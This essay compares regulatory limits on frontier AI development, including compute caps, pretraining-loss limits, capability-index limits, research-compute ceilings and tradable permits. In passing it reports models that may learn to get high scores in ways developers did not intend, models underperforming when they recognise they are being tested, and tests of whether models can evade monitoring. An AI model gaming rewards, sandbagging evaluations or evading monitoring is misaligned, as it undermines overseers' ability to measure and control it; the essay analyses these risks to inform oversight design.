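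If the acceleration comes from a stock of saved-up improvements, it will end when they run out, whereas faster research could sustain it. The choice of cap also depends on how much of the fall came from larger runs, which a nominal cap would have limited, and how much from better methods, which it would not. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effects of larger runs and better methods.

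Anthropic's data give some support to both explanations. Kaplan's December reply to Pachocki included a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had been so flat beforehand. A general speed-up in research should appear at both companies, while a backlog at OpenAI would make the loss curve bend more sharply there.

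### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan grants that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out everything that happens after that stage. As evidence, he compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from Faisal and from the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

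| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models, on Anthropic's scale | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A regulator who measured only loss couldn't tell the first three OpenAI models apart, yet their scores span 22 points. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but that a model with a high loss may still exceed that level.

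A loss limit therefore levels the race only in pretraining, and the odds then depend on reinforcement learning. If one developer gets the same improvement for two thirds of the cost, it wins two all-pay races in three. If two developers are equally good at it, each has an even chance, but together they spend the full value of the prize on reinforcement learning. (A developer that expected this might not pay to reach the limit in the first place.)

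### Comparing losses between companies

Each company measures loss on its own code and with its own tokens, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.70 at Anthropic. When Kaplan published his curve, he warned that only its shape is comparable with OpenAI's. A common limit on loss can't equalise anything until the companies measure loss on the same scale.

A model's average loss per token depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one company's method divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 160, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.81. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters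 instead corrects for this, and defenders of the proposal replied that such an adjustment isn't hard.

As for the private code, Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for all the leading companies. That would solve most of the problem, but the choice of text would still favour some developers. If the text were computer code, a company that trained mostly on other material would have a higher loss and more room under the limit. Patel and Han had trained their models on different data, so they compared them on benchmarks instead of by loss on one fixed text.

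Under a loss limit, developers would also be tempted to avoid training data that resembles the test text, because training on that text would bring a model to the limit sooner. The incentive is the opposite on an ordinary benchmark, where a developer gains if the questions leak into its training data.

Choosing the level of the limit is also difficult, because nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach, since part of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 10 per cent of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, it removes 40 per cent and is presumably a much bigger step. Pachocki himself acknowledges that the floor is unknown. Larsen and colleagues treat the difficulty as a question of when to apply the limit, and they think AI development should slow down now anyway.

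### Gaming the score

A developer can also raise a model's measured loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would give the correct token zero probability.

Subtler versions could still work. Suppose a particular token makes up one in every thousand tokens of the test text. If a developer trains its model to give that token a probability of about one in a billion instead of about one in three, the average loss rises by 0.02. That equals about six weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, and the model would be almost as useful. Zach Stein-Perlman made the general point in a comment to Davidmanheim, who agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

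Auditors could catch much of this gaming. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to reveal any ability the company had hidden. In the example with one rare token, this training should quickly restore the missing probability. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators embedded in companies and, according to The Rupture Brief, thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming.

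Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, because it sincerely thinks these methods are better. The model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction might then be worse, and Larsen and colleagues concede that it could be unclear whether this counts as gaming. They hope a rough standard would improve as people found its loopholes.

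### Reinforcement learning outside the limit

A company that can't improve pretraining has more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, so a limit might push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier training afterwards. Kaplan warns that more reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous as well as more capable, because it has alignment problems of its own. A model trained to get high scores may learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend.

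It is uncertain how far a company could go this way. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those AIs could then probably build still more capable systems without crossing the loss limit.

Larsen and colleagues still see this as a reason to add further limits rather than reject the first one. Agreeing to a loss limit would give companies a common standard and someone to enforce it, which would make it easier to cover reinforcement learning later. A weak limit could make a stronger one seem unnecessary, but they think the benefit of establishing a standard most likely outweighs that danger.

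### Unused algorithms

An algorithmic overhang builds up when developers keep discovering improvements that a cap prevents them from using. Suppose an effective cap stays at 40 for two years while both developers' methods become three times as efficient each year. Their multipliers rise from 2 and 1 to 18 and 9. If the cap then lapsed and they used as many operations as they had at the start (20 and 40), each would have 360 units of effective compute. The effective compute of the best models would grow ninefold in a single generation.

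A company that broke the agreement could make the same jump, and so could anyone who stole the methods. Stein-Perlman objects that if China stole all the accumulated methods, American companies would probably stop holding back. Companies also have time to look for better methods while a limit holds, as Lorica notes in his account of Anthropic's reply. If gw is right about OpenAI, the sharp fall in loss in 2026 shows what happens when a company releases such a backlog, although that backlog wasn't created by a cap.

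Larsen and colleagues take the overhang problem seriously but give several reasons to accept a limit anyway. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. A government might raise the limit gradually or never remove it. Almost every other way of slowing AI also creates an overhang. For example, companies that move chips away from research can move them back, and companies that delay using a new model can start using it all at once. A loss limit creates a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because post-training continues to improve.

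A nominal cap avoids an algorithmic overhang because developers can use each new method as soon as they find it. This is an advantage if the cap may end suddenly, but it comes from letting models improve while the cap is in place.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals. They would support it much more strongly if it came with restrictions on pretraining research, so that fewer unused methods would accumulate.

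### A limit on a capability index

A limit on a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A developer with an advantage in either would reach the same limit as its rivals, but with less compute. This kind of limit is the closest to the effective cap in the model.

The index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. But Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*. A common limit would require developers to use the same tests and to keep replacing them as models mastered the old ones.

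A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use during the test. In a METR note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in how much their answers improve with extra output. A model that scores just below the limit after a short attempt might score well above it after a long one. The regulator would have to fix the amount of computation used in the test, but customers could then use more than that amount.

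Models might also underperform, either because a developer has trained them to or because they recognise they are being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as loss falls. A model would find it harder to manipulate loss of its own accord, because loss is calculated from the probabilities a raw pretrained model assigns to text, not from its answers to questions.

The two measures have accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on the public index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. When its loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR saw no corresponding break in the Epoch index or in its own. METR's hypothesis is that OpenAI's progress came from a changing balance between better prediction and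 better use of output.

That is a good argument for limiting both, and neither company proposes relying on loss alone. Pachocki's limits would include other measurements. Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. The last two concern danger more than competition, so they wouldn't necessarily put developers on equal terms.

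### Limits on algorithm research

A government could instead try to stop the multipliers from growing. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues does this alongside its ceiling on training runs, and Stein-Perlman argues that restricting research matters more than restricting individual models.

Restricting research slows everyone and preserves the leader's advantage. If both developers stopped all research, the leader's efficiency advantage, k, would stay at 2 indefinitely. Under a nominal cap, restrictions that cut yearly growth in efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2 would lengthen the leader's head start from seven and a half months to almost four years.

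The case for such restrictions is therefore strongest when they accompany an effective-compute cap or a loss limit. The cap removes the gap, and the restrictions reduce the overhang. Companies would also lose less from the restrictions, because under an effective-compute cap better methods only save them money.

Enforcement would be difficult because, as Barnett found, many useful ideas need little computing power. An inspector would have to monitor people and small experiments as well as large data centres.

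Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a narrower restriction, under which companies would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Faisal also reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. An equal delay for every company slows research that relies on the best models, but the company with the best model still has it when the delay ends.

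### A ceiling on the share of compute for research

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, rather than limiting individual models. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities research from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and moves most of the difference to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

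A cut from 64 to 15 per cent leaves a company with less than a quarter of its previous research compute. Under the equation Tadepalli uses, with labour unchanged, progress would slow to about 52 per cent of its earlier rate. The proportional reduction is the same for large and small companies, so the ratio between their research budgets doesn't change, and neither does k. Efficiency would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of threefold, and a twofold lead under a nominal cap would last more than 14 months instead of seven and a half.

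Most of the proposal concerns verification. Dean and Larsen want companies to take these steps:

- Log every job on their chips, with its owner, chip type, duration, code and data.
- Convert the chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
- Classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
- Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after a third party has checked them.

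Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. If a tenth of that compute was going to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 96 per cent of the time. If the figure was 2 per cent, the sample would more often than not include none. The auditor would still have to recognise any disguised project in the sample.

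Classification is the method's weak point. The paper acknowledges that it can't define capabilities work precisely, and that a company might mislabel jobs or rent computing power elsewhere. It concludes that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. It recommends that companies report under California's frontier AI law at first, and later in financial disclosures or through another channel with real liability.

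Nearly every other design would benefit from the same records, because an inspector who can't see all of a company's computing can't rule out a secret training run. This is true whether the law limits the number of operations in a run or the loss of the model it produces.

### Tradable permits

Under a cap-and-trade system, a government issues a fixed number of permits and lets companies trade them. For pollution, this limits total emissions, and the firms that can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts. A government could issue permits for training operations in the same way, without finding out any developer's multiplier.

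The drawback of permits is that they go to the developer that can use them most efficiently. If an effective unit is worth the same to both developers but one is twice as efficient, an operation is worth twice as much to that developer, so it would outbid its rival.

A contest gives developers another motive to buy permits, because each permit a developer buys from its rival also lowers the rival's ceiling. Suppose each developer starts with 40 permits in the all-pay auction. The efficient developer has a payoff of 80 and its rival has 0. Each permit the efficient developer buys takes one unit off the effective compute it has to beat, which saves it half a unit of cost. The rival expects no profit, so it would sell its permits for almost nothing. If the efficient developer bought all 40, it would win unopposed with a tiny training run and keep nearly the whole prize.

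Permits for effective compute would not solve this problem. If each developer starts with 40 permits and they can't trade, they tie, and the efficient developer's payoff is 30 while its rival's is 10. One extra permit would let the efficient developer outbid its rival every time and raise its payoff to about 80, so it would pay up to 50 for that permit. The rival would lose only 10 by selling, so both could gain from a single trade, which would be enough to undo the levelling.

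In the lottery, small trades bring the two developers no joint gain while both use all their permits, because what one wins the other loses. A complete buyout would still be profitable, since a developer without a rival needs to spend almost nothing. A regulator could limit how many permits one developer may hold, but a limit low enough to keep the contest even would prevent most trades.

### The information problem and the case for a nominal cap

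A nominal cap requires only a count of operations, so a developer gains nothing by seeming inefficient and doesn't have to show anyone its algorithms.

That second advantage is large, because the evidence an auditor would need is what companies most want to hide. METR saw this kind of evidence at Anthropic before the company redacted most of it, so an auditor can work with secret information. But even with that access, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what much of it meant. Outsiders would also have to trust the auditor's multiplier without being able to check it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with about as much access as its internal risk teams, which would help with both loss limits and audits.

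Counting operations may be especially attractive to governments that distrust each other, because they could estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, without seeing the model. To check a loss limit, an inspector has to test the model itself and read the training code for signs of gaming, and few countries would allow a rival to do either.

Counting operations has problems too. Companies can split runs, leave out earlier stages of training or distil a larger model, and outsiders badly misjudged how many operations recent Claude models took. But these disputes are about what happened on particular chips, and good logs can settle most of them. A dispute about a multiplier may have no single right answer, because the multiplier changes with the scale, the test and the reference method.

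The choice between the two caps therefore depends on how much damage a measurement error does. In the all-pay auction, even a small error can decide the outcome. If it favours the efficient developer, the result is no more lopsided than under a nominal cap of 40, and the regulator has paid for a useless audit. If it favours the other developer, the efficient one makes no profit. A regulator who believes a tiny lead wins everything has good reason to count operations and accept the gap, or to limit loss directly and check it very carefully.

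Audit errors matter much less when training involves luck. In the lottery with an effective cap of 15, if the auditor puts the efficient developer's multiplier at 1.5 instead of 2, that developer can reach 20 effective units against its rival's 15. It then wins 57 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under a nominal cap of 15. The audit therefore removes more than half of the developer's advantage in the odds, even though it misses half of its efficiency advantage over the reference method.
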